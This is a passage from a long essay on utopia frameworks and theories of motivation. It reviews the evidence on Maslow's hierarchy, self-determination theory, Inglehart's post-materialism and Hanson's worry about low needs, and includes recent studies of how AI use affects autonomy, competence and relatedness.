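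Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing future suffering, has a different objection, which MichaelA quotes. He is responding to the common argument that we should make sure humanity survives and let our wiser descendants decide what to do. Gloor says this works best in futures where careful and compassionate people are in charge, which are also the futures that need it least. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where things go wrong before such people get to decide. This is a good reason to work directly on preventing the worst outcomes, as well as on keeping options open.

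### Who decides that the reflection is over

Ord doesn't want a formal structure for the long reflection, partly because a badly designed one could trap people in a mistake. Without one, nobody would have the authority to declare the reflection finished, and the first group to send out settlers who could never be called back might end it for everyone.

People might also never agree. MacAskill has suggested that they could then compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss. A reader of his essay proposed that society should never settle on a final answer, so that it could always improve. This avoids stopping too soon, but it would rule out any great goods that require a permanent commitment. It also makes the ability to change course valuable in itself, whereas MacAskill values it mainly for the outcomes it leads to.

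### The verdict on the common-sense utopia

The common-sense utopia seems to have all five societal primary goods. Nozick would approve of its range of cultures, provided people can really leave the one they are in.

Whether the society is a viatopia depends on how much value it already has and what could happen next. On the linear view, its current value is 0.0001, so it is not a viatopia if it never changes. If it has a 60% chance of reaching a best feasible future, its expected value is about 0.6 and it is a viatopia, although daily life might be the same in both cases. On an easygoing view that values it at 0.8, it is a viatopia even if it never changes.

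If people had engineered their society's contentment, they would have little reason to ask whether they were missing anything. Digital beings might be the first to notice a serious mistake, especially if people owned them. Former slaves helped end slavery by describing what it was like, but an owner could train a digital being never to complain.

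## Do theories of motivation describe people correctly?

Several of the frameworks above depend on claims about what people are like. Yudkowsky expects people without real challenges to get bored, and VanderWeele chose his domains partly because almost everyone wants them. Psychologists study such claims through theories of motivation, which try to explain what moves people to act. Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs is the most famous, but self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in a 1985 book, has far more evidence behind it.

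### What Maslow claimed

Maslow (1943), in *A Theory of Human Motivation*, made three claims that are worth separating, because the evidence for them differs:

1. *The list*: people have five kinds of basic need, which are physiological needs such as food, then safety, love, esteem and self-actualization (becoming everything one is capable of becoming).
2. *Dominance*: someone who lacks several of these will most want the one that comes earliest on the list.
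3. *Emergence*: when people have mostly satisfied one need, they start to want the next.

Dominance is easiest to see in a starving man, who dreams about food, forgets about poetry and new shoes, and imagines utopia as a place with plenty to eat. Once he can count on his meals, other needs emerge. He begins to worry about safety, then feels the lack of friends or a wife, and may forget that he "sneered at love" when he was hungry. Maslow thought that even someone with love and respect would often become restless unless he was doing what he was fitted for.

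Maslow did not think people deal with one need at a time. For example, he supposed that the average citizen had satisfied 85% of his physiological needs, 70% of his safety needs, 50% of his love needs, 40% of his esteem needs and 10% of his need for self-actualization, though he said the figures were arbitrary. He also listed exceptions. Some people want esteem more than love, some artists create however little they have, and martyrs give up everything for an ideal. People who have been out of work for years may be content for the rest of their lives if they can get enough food, an extreme case of an adaptive preference. Dominance is also only about what people want, and they may have other reasons for what they do.

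These qualifications make the theory more believable but harder to test, because almost any order of wants would fit one of the exceptions. Maslow admitted that he had little sound data and relied mostly on clinical experience. He knew least about self-actualization, the top of the list, and left it for future research because people who had satisfied all their other needs were rare in his society. That makes his theory harder to apply to a world of abundance, where such people might be the majority.

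### Where the pyramid came from

Maslow never drew a pyramid. Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019), in *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, searched his writings and archive for one without success, and traced the image to management writers. In 1957 Douglas McGregor warned an audience at MIT that he would overgeneralise Maslow's ideas and ignore important qualifications. A version of the talk then sent to all 30,000 members of the American Management Association left out the warning and any mention of Maslow. The same year, Keith Davis drew the needs as a flight of steps, with a flag and an executive in business dress. Charles McDermid, a consultant, turned them into a pyramid in 1960, in an article on how to get "maximum motivation at lowest cost". Maslow did little to correct it in the remaining ten years of his life.

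Bridgman and colleagues would prefer to depict Maslow's hierarchy of needs as a ladder. Someone on a ladder has hands and feet on several rungs at once and can climb down as well as up, whereas a pyramid suggests that each person occupies a single level. Bridgman and colleagues also blame McGregor for the idea that a satisfied need no longer motivates anyone, which is a little unfair, since Maslow himself wrote that "a want that is satisfied is no longer a want". But Maslow thought that most people's needs were only partly satisfied, so several would motivate them at once. The objection that people pursue more than one need at a time therefore applies to the pyramid rather than to Maslow's theory, though he did claim that higher needs emerge as lower ones are satisfied.

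### Early tests

*Maslow Reconsidered* (1976), by Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell, reviewed the evidence. Ten of the studies it covered tested Maslow's list of needs with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together. If Maslow was right, people's answers about friendship should resemble each other more than they resemble answers about safety. Three other studies asked people to rank the needs. The thirteen studies only partly supported the hierarchy.

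If dominance is true, the less people have satisfied a need, the more important it should be to them. Wahba and Bridwell found no clear evidence of this in surveys, except for self-actualization. Emergence is about change, so the best way to test it is to follow the same people over time. The studies that did so did not support it. In one, Douglas Hall and Khalil Nougaim (1968) followed young managers for several years and thought career stage explained changes in what the managers wanted better than Maslow's theory did.

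Studying managers with steady jobs is a poor way to test what happens when people escape from hunger or danger. Wahba and Bridwell also found Maslow's terms so vague that they called his theory "almost a nontestable theory". Their review therefore shows that the hierarchy lacked support, not that it is false. In *Self Actualization Myths*, Compton (2018) defends Maslow by pointing out that Wahba and Bridwell did find some people who were motivated more by their own goals and values than by anything they lacked. But people can differ in this way without having progressed from one kind of motive to the other.

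*Maslow and the motivation hierarchy* reports a better result for Maslow. Its questionnaire measured how far people had satisfied each of his five needs, and satisfaction of each need statistically predicted satisfaction of the next one up. However, a good job can bring someone security, colleagues and respect all at once, and anxious people reported less satisfaction of every need, so circumstances and temperament may explain part of the pattern. The questionnaire also didn't measure what people want, which is what Maslow's theory is about.

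Dominance describes people much better in emergencies. In 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota cut the diet of 36 healthy volunteers roughly in half for about six months. The men became obsessed with food, and many collected recipes and lost interest in sex. Most kept to the diet anyway. They were conscientious objectors who had volunteered partly to help scientists learn how to treat famine victims. They wanted food more than anything but acted on an ideal, which fits the distinction Maslow had drawn between wanting and doing.

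### A survey of 123 countries

The largest study of these questions is *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), by Louis Tay and Ed Diener. They used Gallup survey answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries to study six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. Most of the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the person had lacked money for food in the past year. Tay and Diener compared the answers with how people rated their lives overall and how they had felt the day before.

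Whether people had met these needs accounted for 13% of the variation in how they rated their lives. Food and shelter contributed 63% of that, or about 8 of the 13 percentage points. When Tay and Diener added income to the analysis, the contribution of food and shelter fell to 24%. Money helps people partly by buying food, so an analysis that includes both has to divide their shared contribution between them, and the drop doesn't show that food matters less than it first seemed.

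The needs accounted for more of the variation in positive feelings, 23%, and most of this came from respect and social needs. A hedonist would therefore give more weight to friendship and respect than someone who relied on people's overall ratings of their lives. People also rated their lives more highly in countries where more of their fellow citizens had met their needs, even after accounting for how well the people giving the ratings had met their own.

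The most important result for Maslow's theory is that meeting each need was linked to well-being largely regardless of whether people had met the others. Among people who were short of food, those with friends to count on tended to feel better than those without. This is strong evidence against the popular idea that love and respect do little for people until they are fed and safe.

Tay and Diener's finding is much weaker evidence against Maslow, because his claim was about what people want. A hungry man might think only of bread and still be better off with a friend beside him. Tay and Diener also couldn't distinguish someone who had missed a few meals from someone who was starving, since both would answer yes to the question about money for food. Their results therefore leave open whether extreme hunger drives out all other desires.

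Surveys like this also can't show what causes what. Having friends may make people cheerful, but cheerful people also find it easier to make friends, and someone in a good mood may be more likely to say that others respect them.

The percentages are also easy to misread. They measure how much of the difference in happiness between people is associated with a need, which depends on how much people differ in meeting that need. If everyone in a country had enough to eat, food would explain none of the differences in happiness there, although everyone would be miserable without it. As countries become richer, we should expect food and shelter to explain less of the difference, even if human nature stays the same.

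### How many needs there are

Maslow listed five needs, Tay and Diener six, and Max-Neef and colleagues nine. In 2010, Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues kept the basic structure of Maslow's hierarchy but revised it to fit evolutionary biology, replacing self-actualization with parenting at the top.

Collecting more data will not settle every disagreement between these lists, because the number of needs depends partly on how finely we divide them. Maslow said that one could list almost any number of bodily needs, depending on how specifically one described them. He also put self-respect and respect from other people under one heading, though someone else could reasonably separate them. Psychologists can, however, test whether a need on one list helps to explain people's lives after allowing for everything on another list.

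### Self-determination theory

Deci and Ryan's theory has three needs, in no order of priority: *autonomy*, the need to act willingly; *competence*, the need to be effective at what one does; and *relatedness*, the need to feel connected to other people. According to the theory, people need all three throughout their lives to do well. When these needs are met, people are also more likely to do things out of interest rather than because of pressure or rewards. In an early experiment by Deci, described in Simply Psychology's *Self-Determination Theory of Motivation*, paying people for something they already enjoyed could reduce their interest in it once the pay stopped.

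Extensive evidence links the three needs to well-being. In a meta-analysis, Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) combined 4,561 results from 881 samples, covering 443,556 people. People who had more support from others for their autonomy, competence and relatedness reported much higher well-being. They also performed better, but that link was only small to moderate. Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2023), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, reviewed 60 meta-analyses and found strong support for the theory, while noting gaps and limitations in the methods. Ryan is one of the theory's founders, so a similar review by sceptics would be useful.

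Using many samples reduces random error but does not remove a bias that they all share. Much of this research relies on people's own reports, so a happy employee may describe her manager as supportive because she is happy. Feeling capable, free and close to others is also a large part of what most of us mean by feeling good, so some of the connection between these needs and well-being may be true almost by definition. Experiments that change one need at a time avoid the problem of happiness influencing how people report their needs, but most are short.

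Some critics say the emphasis on autonomy reflects Western individualism. Supporters reply that autonomy is different from independence. Suppose a woman takes over the family farm because her parents ask her to. If she agrees with their reasons, she is acting autonomously, even though she is doing what they want.

Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the criticism with about a thousand students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, satisfying each of the three needs went with greater reported well-being, even among students who had little desire for it. This suggests that autonomy can be good for people who don't particularly want it. Students from different countries are more alike than the populations they come from, but *From happiness to meaning*, a systematic review of positive psychology, also finds that satisfying these needs predicts well-being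 across cultures.

### What AI does to the three needs

Research on AI and the three needs is recent, and most of it concerns studying or office work. Students surveyed in *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) thought chatbots had helped them most with competence, less with autonomy and least with relatedness. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where students in classes that used AI gained much less in relatedness than in the other two needs. This is plausible, because a chatbot can explain a calculation in seconds, but getting to know classmates takes weeks.

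People can feel competent using a tool without being able to do the same work unaided. *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 269 people used AI passively, collaborated with it, or wrote without it. According to Penn State, the passive users felt nearly 20% less ownership of their work than people who wrote unaided. They also found the work nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do it alone. Their confidence and sense of meaning were still lower after a second task, in which everyone wrote without AI. Collaborating with the AI had no such effects.

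Yet the passive users enjoyed the first task more, and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. A company that judged its software by how much people liked using it would encourage the kind of use that left them less confident. The experiment took less than half an hour, so we don't know whether passive users would be worse off in the end, though self-determination theory gives a reason to expect it. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people's desire to do a task without AI fell sharply after they had used it.

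Other effects look small so far. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some participants were told that an AI system had written them. Those participants found the task very slightly less meaningful and were 13% less likely to offer a slogan of their own, a difference that came mainly from the Dutch. The paper also cites studies of whole working populations that found little connection between AI and job satisfaction. But generative AI accounted for only about 5% of American working hours in early 2026, so we can learn very little from these studies about a society where machines do nearly everything.

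The most puzzling result concerns relatedness. *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 295 people, in which an AI agent asked most of the participants to help it design a messaging app. It first chatted with some of them for five minutes about music and films, claiming to share some of their tastes, while the others filled in a questionnaire. As the theory predicts, people felt better and less lonely when the agent made helping optional and explained what difference their help would make. But people's mood improved more if they had not had the friendly chat.

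Five minutes may be too short to create a real connection, and some people may have disliked hearing a machine claim to love Taylor Swift. The experiment suggests that an AI system can behave like a friend without meeting the need that a friend meets, but it doesn't show that people can do without relatedness. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a study of AI companions from October 2026, predicts that users who see their companion as more human will report that it satisfies their needs better. As with the widower, such reports would not show whether the need for affection is met.

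### Which claims hold up, and how to test the rest

Maslow's list of needs is a reasonable guide to what goes with a better life in most places, though not the only reasonable one. His claim that an unmet basic need dominates a person's other motives is well supported for severe hunger but poorly supported for people in ordinary circumstances. His claim that higher needs emerge once lower ones are met has the weakest support of the three, and it matters most for a rich society. There is better evidence for self-determination theory's claim that autonomy, competence and relatedness are good for people. Nobody has shown that these three are all that people need once they are fed and safe.

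To test emergence better, researchers could recruit people with low, unreliable incomes and guarantee a randomly chosen group of them enough to live on for ten years. Every few months, they could ask everyone in the study what they would give up for a safer street, more time with friends or more interesting work. If Maslow is right, people with the guarantee should become less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and more willing to make them first for love and later for esteem. If Hall and Nougaim are right, what people want should depend more on their age and career than on whether they have the guarantee.

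Research on AI needs longer experiments too. Researchers at Utrecht University and Emlyon Business School have registered a trial, *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, that will pair people at random with a human or an AI co-worker and measure all three needs. It is due to finish in January 2029, but it uses a single online task. To find out whether AI meets people's needs or only makes them feel that it does, researchers would have to follow users for years, test what they can still do without AI, and ask their friends and families as well.

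## Can a theory of motivation tell us what society will or should become?

The claim that higher needs emerge once lower ones are met has weak support, but some writers on AI use it to predict what people will do with abundance. A November 2023 essay from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, predicts that AI, clean energy and asteroid mining will provide "effectively unlimited material abundance". It says people will then stop worrying about the lower levels of Maslow's hierarchy and have room for "the finer values of life". Another essay from the centre, *Augmented intelligence can inspire humanity to significantly upgrade everything*, predicts a move from the job economy to a "self-actualization economy". Lon Douglas Waford of Idaho State University argues that robots, fusion power and AI will meet every need in the hierarchy and enable "mass self-actualization".

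Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Machines will meet everyone's lower needs.
2. People who have met their lower needs turn to higher ones, and finally to self-actualization.
3. So society will come to revolve around self-actualization.
4. That will be good.

The first three steps are a forecast, and the fourth is a value judgement. The forecast has a gap even if Maslow was right about people, because he put love and esteem between safety and self-actualization, and a machine can't provide other people's respect the way it can provide food.

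### Whether the top of the hierarchy is good

If psychologists discovered that people seek revenge once their other needs are met, we would not conclude that a good society has a lot of revenge. We think better of self-actualization because we already have some standard for judging motives, and that standard didn't come from a theory of motivation.

Maslow also wanted his theory to set the standard for what society should become. In a passage that The Marginalian (2013) reproduces, he hopes to make human needs and aspirations "the fundamental basis from which to derive all social institutions, philosophy, ethics". But what fulfils one person can harm others. A talented fraudster, for example, might feel most fulfilled when stealing pensioners' savings. The New Atlantis' *Abraham Maslow and the All-American Self* observes that becoming everything one is capable of becoming "leaves a lot of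 room for moral ugliness".

Maslow would have denied that such a man was self-actualizing. He claimed that self-actualizing people "tend to be better human beings" by any operational definition (quoted in Philosophy for Life's *Abraham Maslow, empirical spirituality and the crisis of values*). In a later passage, he says that they are all, "without one single exception", devoted to a cause outside themselves (quoted in Kaufman, 2022).

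The way Maslow chose whom to study weakens these claims. He began with two teachers he admired, the anthropologist Ruth Benedict and the psychologist Max Wertheimer, and added historical figures such as Abraham Lincoln and Albert Einstein. As the psychologist M. Brewster Smith objected in 1973, someone who picks people he admires and lists what they have in common will end up with a list of things he admires. Maslow found no exceptions to his claims partly because he would not have chosen to study a brilliant and ruthless conqueror.

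Maslow's best reply came from an experiment on chickens. Chickens allowed to choose their own food differ in how well they choose, and the good choosers grow bigger and stronger. When the experimenter fed the bad choosers what the good choosers had picked, they grew stronger too. Maslow thought that the choices of the healthiest people could likewise show what is good for everyone. The argument works for chickens because everyone agrees on what a healthy chicken is, and weight is an easy way to measure it. With people, we would first have to agree on who the good choosers are, and people with different values, such as a monk and a stockbroker, would pick different ones.

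### Eupsychia and Walden Two

Maslow also described the society he hoped for, most directly in *Eupsychia* (Maslow, 1961). He called it Eupsychia, meaning roughly "good psyche", and imagined it as the culture that a thousand self-actualizing people would create on an island where nobody interfered with them. According to P2P Foundation's *Abraham Maslow's Eupsychian Society, Education, and Management*, he wanted to rebuild Western education around producing such people, inspired partly by Aldous Huxley's novel *Island*, whose citizens learn the arts of good sex, dancing and dying. *Eupsychian management and the millennium* (Payne, 2000) describes Maslow's vision of firms run by self-actualizing managers who help employees at every level self-actualize too.

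If the island were peaceful, that might show only that Maslow had admitted peaceful people. Their children would be a less select group. Even the founders could quarrel. One might want to preserve a forest that another wanted to clear for an observatory, and the fact that both were self-actualizing would not settle the dispute.

Maslow thought that satisfying basic needs was the main path to greater humanness for ordinary people, and that under good conditions they can be expected to show affection, honesty and kindness (Sosteric, 2026). This is probably partly right, because hungry and frightened people often treat each other badly. But many slaveholders kept owning slaves even though they had plenty to eat, loving families and the respect of their neighbours.

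B. F. Skinner, another American psychologist, imagined a very different community in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). He gave little weight to inner needs and thought that people's behaviour depends on its past consequences. About a thousand people live in his community, and a small board of planners arranges their surroundings so that good behaviour is rewarding. Members work about four hours a day for labour credits, and unpleasant jobs earn more credits per hour. Small children learn self-control by carrying a lollipop that they may eat later if they haven't licked it. Members don't elect the planners, and hardly any of them object, because the planners have also shaped what members want.

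The critic Joseph Wood Krutch called the society in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* an "ignoble" utopia. The psychologist Carl Rogers, who debated Skinner in 1956, asked who would do the controlling and who would choose its goals. A science of behaviour can help someone raise contented children or train obedient soldiers, but that person has to decide which to do. Skinner replied that parents, advertisers and governments control behaviour anyway, so we may as well do it carefully. That is a fair point about methods, but for goals he appealed to the survival of the culture, which is a poor guide because some brutal cultures have survived for a long time.

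A resident of Walden Two who wants nothing more has an adaptive preference that somebody deliberately produced. Maslow would see a stunted person, while a hedonist might see nothing wrong. Learning more about how the conditioning works cannot settle their disagreement.

### Why people's wants don't add up to a society

Even if everyone wanted to spend their time on self-actualization, the forecast could still be wrong, because they might not get a society that allowed it.

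One reason is status. Some goods, such as a place at the most exclusive school, are valuable largely because other people don't have them. If a hundred families compete for ten places and each pays for ten hours of tutoring a week, the same ten children may get in as would have without tutoring, and all hundred children lose ten hours a week. The economist Fred Hirsch compared this to a crowd where everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

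This is a particular problem for Maslow's theory because esteem comes just before self-actualization. If esteem requires above-average status, about half of people will never get past that level, however rich they are. A society can reduce the problem by having many kinds of status, so that a mediocre chess player can be the best baritone in his choir. But people often care most about the ranking that everyone else cares about, which limits how much this helps.

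Some evidence suggests that people care less about their share as the stakes rise. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites experiments in which players rejected unfair offers less often when the sum was larger, and takes this as a sign that cooperation increases with wealth. But players may have rejected fewer offers simply because refusing costs more when the sum is larger.

 

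Competition can also wear away things that nearly everyone values. A firm that gives its staff Fridays off to paint or study may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if the owners and customers of both would prefer a world with free Fridays. Over long periods, small differences in growth rates matter more than what most people want. If 99% of an economy belongs to people who are content to grow their wealth by 1% a year, and the other 1% to people who grow theirs by 3%, the second group will own half of the economy after about 234 years.

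Laws can prevent this, as limits on working hours do. Markets can also turn unattractive motives to good use. In the discussion under his blog post *Is Maslow's hierarchy of needs a pernicious doctrine?*, Bates (2011) argues that it hardly matters to a community whether people want wealth or something nobler, because the market makes their actions mutually beneficial. He is too optimistic about markets in general, but he is right that predicting what people will get requires knowing the rules as well as what they want.

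### Inglehart's forecast

The best real test of a forecast like this began in 1971. Drawing on Maslow, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart predicted that Western Europeans would slowly put less weight on economic and physical security, which he called *materialist* values, and more on freedom, self-expression and quality of life, which he called *post-materialist* values.

Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, explains changes in values with two hypotheses. The *scarcity hypothesis* is that people give priority to their most pressing needs. The *socialisation hypothesis* is that people's basic values mostly settle before adulthood. If both are right, people who grew up poor will stay fairly materialist after they become rich, and a society's values will change mainly as those people die and their grandchildren grow up.

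In 1970, surveys in six Western European countries found that materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25. This gap could have arisen because people become more materialist as they age, in which case society as a whole would not change. To check, Inglehart followed each generation through 35 years of surveys. None became more materialist overall, and most became slightly less so. Across the six countries, materialists outnumbered post-materialists 4 to 1 in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly ahead. In the United States, post-materialists went from a third as numerous as materialists to twice as numerous.

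Few social scientists have made a prediction this bold and then seen the data move in the predicted direction for decades. The prediction still falls short of what the writers on abundance need, because freedom of speech and a say in government are not the same as self-actualization.

### What four questions can measure

Much of the evidence comes from a survey question that asks people to pick the two most important of four goals for their country: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting freedom of speech. Those who pick order and prices count as materialists, those who pick the other two count as post-materialists, and everyone else counts as mixed.

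Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, point out that Inglehart's list has no item for someone who is afraid of losing their job. In the early 1980s, inflation fell and unemployment rose across much of Western Europe. People who stopped worrying about prices and started worrying about work had to pick something else, so they could no longer count as materialists. This would also explain why Duch (1994) found that higher unemployment went with more post-materialist answers, when Inglehart's theory implies the opposite.

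To test this, Clarke and colleagues ran an experiment in Canada in 1996, when inflation was 1.6% and unemployment 9.7%. About half of the roughly 1,400 participants got the usual list. The rest got one with "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices".

| Economic goal on the list | Materialist | Mixed | Post-materialist | Post-materialists minus materialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting rising prices | 25% | 58% | 17% | −8 |
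| Creating more jobs | 38% | 51% | 11% | −27 |

Changing one item moved the balance by 19 points, enough to cast doubt on much of the trend since the early 1980s, but it doesn't explain why the young and old already differed so much in 1970. Inglehart and Paul Abramson replied that inflation does affect the answers, but a trend remains after allowing for it.

Davis and Davenport (1999), in *Assessing the Validity of the Postmaterialism Index*, raised a more basic doubt. Someone who picked two of the four goals at random would have a one-in-six (17%) chance of counting as a post-materialist, which is also the share in the Canadian survey with the usual list. If people hold one set of values or the other, their first choice should help predict their second, but Davis and Davenport argued that it doesn't. Inglehart and Abramson answered that the index does predict people's views on other issues.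 Both could be right, since a crude measure can be nearly useless for classifying one person and still show how large groups differ.

### Why the shift slowed

By 2006 the shift had tapered off in the six countries. The two youngest generations were, if anything, slightly less post-materialist than the two before them. Inglehart blamed stagnant incomes, cuts to the welfare state and high youth unemployment, which had left young people no more secure than their parents.

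Inglehart developed this explanation with Pippa Norris in *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* (2017). Rich economies had kept growing, but almost all the gains went to people at the top. The heads of large American companies earned 20 times as much as the average worker in 1965 and 354 times as much in 2012. Inglehart and Norris also think post-materialism became "its own grave-digger" because its supporters drew politics away from redistribution towards cultural issues, which let inequality grow and provoked a backlash among older and less secure voters. They add that the standard of an acceptable life keeps rising. A car was once a luxury and is now part of the minimum in rich countries, so people can own more than their grandparents did and still feel poor.

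The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, describes the promise that AI *could* give all of humanity a higher standard of living than people in the wealthiest nations have now. For Inglehart's mechanism to work, people would have to grow up taking that standard of living for granted. Inglehart and Norris expect the opposite from an unregulated AI economy, where machines could replace almost anyone and most people would be at the mercy of a few owners. Nearly everyone could feel insecure in such an economy, even if it were enormously productive.

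The explanation is also a little convenient, because Inglehart says that people's *sense* of security is what counts, and if we measure that sense by their values, no result could count against his theory. Norway is a useful check because it was getting richer and was one of the most equal countries in the world. Statistics Norway's *Social indicators 1980-2004* reports that materialistic values had nonetheless been spreading there since the late 1980s. The Norwegian survey asked different questions, and economic inequality was increasing, but the trend is still hard to reconcile with the theory.

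The evidence from politics is mixed. Inglehart and Norris show that non-economic issues overtook economic ones in the manifestos of parties in thirteen Western democracies around 1983. LSE's *Testing Ronald Inglehart's value change theory* (2021) reports little sign of a shift to post-materialist issues in Western European manifestos between 1990 and 2019. These findings are compatible because Inglehart's scheme classes some non-economic issues, such as crime and order, as materialist. A party that talks less about wages and more about policing has therefore not become post-materialist. Voters have changed in some respects. *Generational (re)alignment*, which covers 17 Western European party systems from 2002 to 2020, finds that younger generations vote more closely in line with their views on immigration, the environment and LGBTQ+ rights than older generations do, but finds no such difference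 for income redistribution.

Outside the West, wealth has predicted people's values less well. Income per head in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the direction Inglehart would expect, but the gap between them grew. Over the same period, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong but fell slightly in Canada. History and culture evidently affect how people's values change as they become more secure.

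### Hanson's praise of low needs

Robin Hanson accepts much the same psychology as the writers on abundance and draws a gloomier conclusion. In "In Praise of Low Needs", an undated essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he worries that people who rise up the hierarchy will stop growing. His argument has these premises:

1. Human abilities have grown about ten-million-fold so far, and filling the universe with life would take another three to ten leaps of that size.
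2. Nearly all of this growth happened while people were focused mainly on low needs.
3. As people get richer, their attention moves to higher needs.
4. People who focus on higher needs grow and innovate less in meeting the lower ones.
5. A universe full of life would be far better than one that is almost entirely dead.

He concludes that our descendants might settle for comfortable stability and might find it hard to start growing again. He says only that this is worth "at least a bit of worry".

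The first premise is right that there is a long way to go. Three ten-million-fold leaps multiply to 10^21, which Hanson says would be enough to give one in a thousand stars in the observable universe a population like Earth's. Most of those stars are too far away to reach, but by Forethought's figure 10^22 are within reach, and the same growth would populate one in ten of them. Ten leaps would mean one person for every atom in the observable universe, which is too extreme to need planning for. But most of this growth could be copying, since a civilisation that had learned to settle a few stars might need very little further invention to settle a billion more.

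The second premise is true but proves little. Until recently nearly everyone was poor, so people focused on low needs were responsible for nearly everything. To show that low needs drove the growth, we would have to compare people focused on them with people who weren't. Some of the latter were very useful. Robert Boyle, for example, was the son of one of the richest men in Ireland, and his work on gases helped prepare the way for the steam engine.

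Hanson supports the third premise with Maslow's hierarchy, though he remarks that few people offer much concrete evidence for it. He doesn't need the hierarchy, because it would be enough for rich people to lose interest in material growth for any reason. He suggests they might also do so because wealth brings back the values of our forager ancestors. But he still needs evidence that the change is happening, and the best evidence is Inglehart's. If the shift has stalled, there is less reason for both Hanson's fear and the hopes of the writers on abundance.

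Inglehart's data offer some support for Hanson on the fourth premise. Across the societies he compares, people with survival values, which include materialism, are more likely to favour developing technology (a correlation of 0.78) and to think that science will help humanity (0.60). He also noted in 2008 that India and China, which were still in a phase of rising materialism, were growing by about 7% and 10% a year. However, poor countries can grow quickly by adopting what others have already invented. The United States had twice as many post-materialists as materialists in 2006, and American companies went on to build many of the most advanced AI systems. A country can therefore produce a great deal of technology even when people there say in surveys that they want less emphasis on it.

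Growth also would not stop just because most people lost interest. The 1% who grow at 3% a year would carry on, and AI systems could do the research without having any needs. Hanson's worry is much more plausible if the contented majority forbids everyone else to expand, perhaps through a world government. Growth would then stop because of political power as much as psychology.

The last premise is a value judgement, and the frameworks differ on it. On a linear view, stopping early would lose nearly all potential value, but if only needs matter, it would lose nothing as long as everyone alive had enough. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* proposes that diminishing returns and pressure to cooperate may be why no other civilisation has visibly filled the universe, and someone could see stopping for those reasons as sensible.

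Hanson warns that artists assume the world is better with more art, and scientists assume it is better with more science. People who love growth may make the same assumption about growth. Hanson and the writers on abundance make nearly the same forecast, but he dreads the future they welcome, so their disagreement can't be about motivation.

### What motives rule out

Defenders of these theories can retreat to the more modest claim that motives limit which arrangements people will tolerate for long. Children in Israeli kibbutzim (collective communities) once slept in communal houses instead of with their parents. Parents increasingly wanted their children at home, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had ended the practice. Twin Oaks, a community founded in Virginia in 1967 on the model of *Walden Two*, still uses labour credits but has abandoned most of the novel's behavioural engineering.

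This reply is sound and makes theories of motivation useful to anyone designing a society. If self-determination theory is right, a planner should know in advance that people will be unhappy if they have no say over their own lives. But unhappy people can't always change their society. Slavery lasted for thousands of years although slaves hated it. Motives constrained the kibbutzim much more because parents could vote or leave, so how much motives constrain a future society will depend on whether its members can do either.

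Compton makes a bolder defence. He cites research suggesting that the progression through Maslow's needs is easier to see in whole societies than in individuals, with more people seeking self-actualization once most have met their basic needs. That fits the rise of post-materialism up to 2006. But the pattern might also arise because a country has to grow enough food before it can spare people to staff universities and theatres, whatever its citizens want most.

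### What would settle it

Two surveys are collecting new data on the forecast. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024, and the first country in the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* started interviewing in December 2025. If Inglehart is right, young adults should be more post-materialist than their parents in countries where ordinary people became more secure, but not where only the rich gained. Researchers would have to measure security separately, by the risk of losing a job or a home, and let people name jobs as well as prices as a priority. It would be better still to observe what people give up, because taking a pay cut to have time for the cello is stronger evidence of what someone values than ticking "freedom of speech" on a survey.

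Testing Hanson's fourth premise instead requires comparing places that are equally rich but differ in their values. If the more post-materialist ones consistently invented less, built less and blocked more new technology, he would have good reason to worry.

No survey could settle whether any of this would be good. If researchers found that everyone who grows up secure turns to self-actualization and is happier for it, a hedonist would welcome the happiness, but Hanson could still object that these people had stopped growing. Answering him would require an argument about the value of a large and living universe.

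## What is known about people who no longer have to work

No society has yet freed everyone from work, but many people have lost their jobs, retired, won lotteries or received regular payments from researchers. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of what people would do with abundance. Writers who rely on Maslow expect people with secure incomes to turn to learning and art, while Yudkowsky expects people without real challenges to get bored. According to self-determination theory, the outcome should depend on whether people still feel free, capable and close to others.

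### A village without its factory

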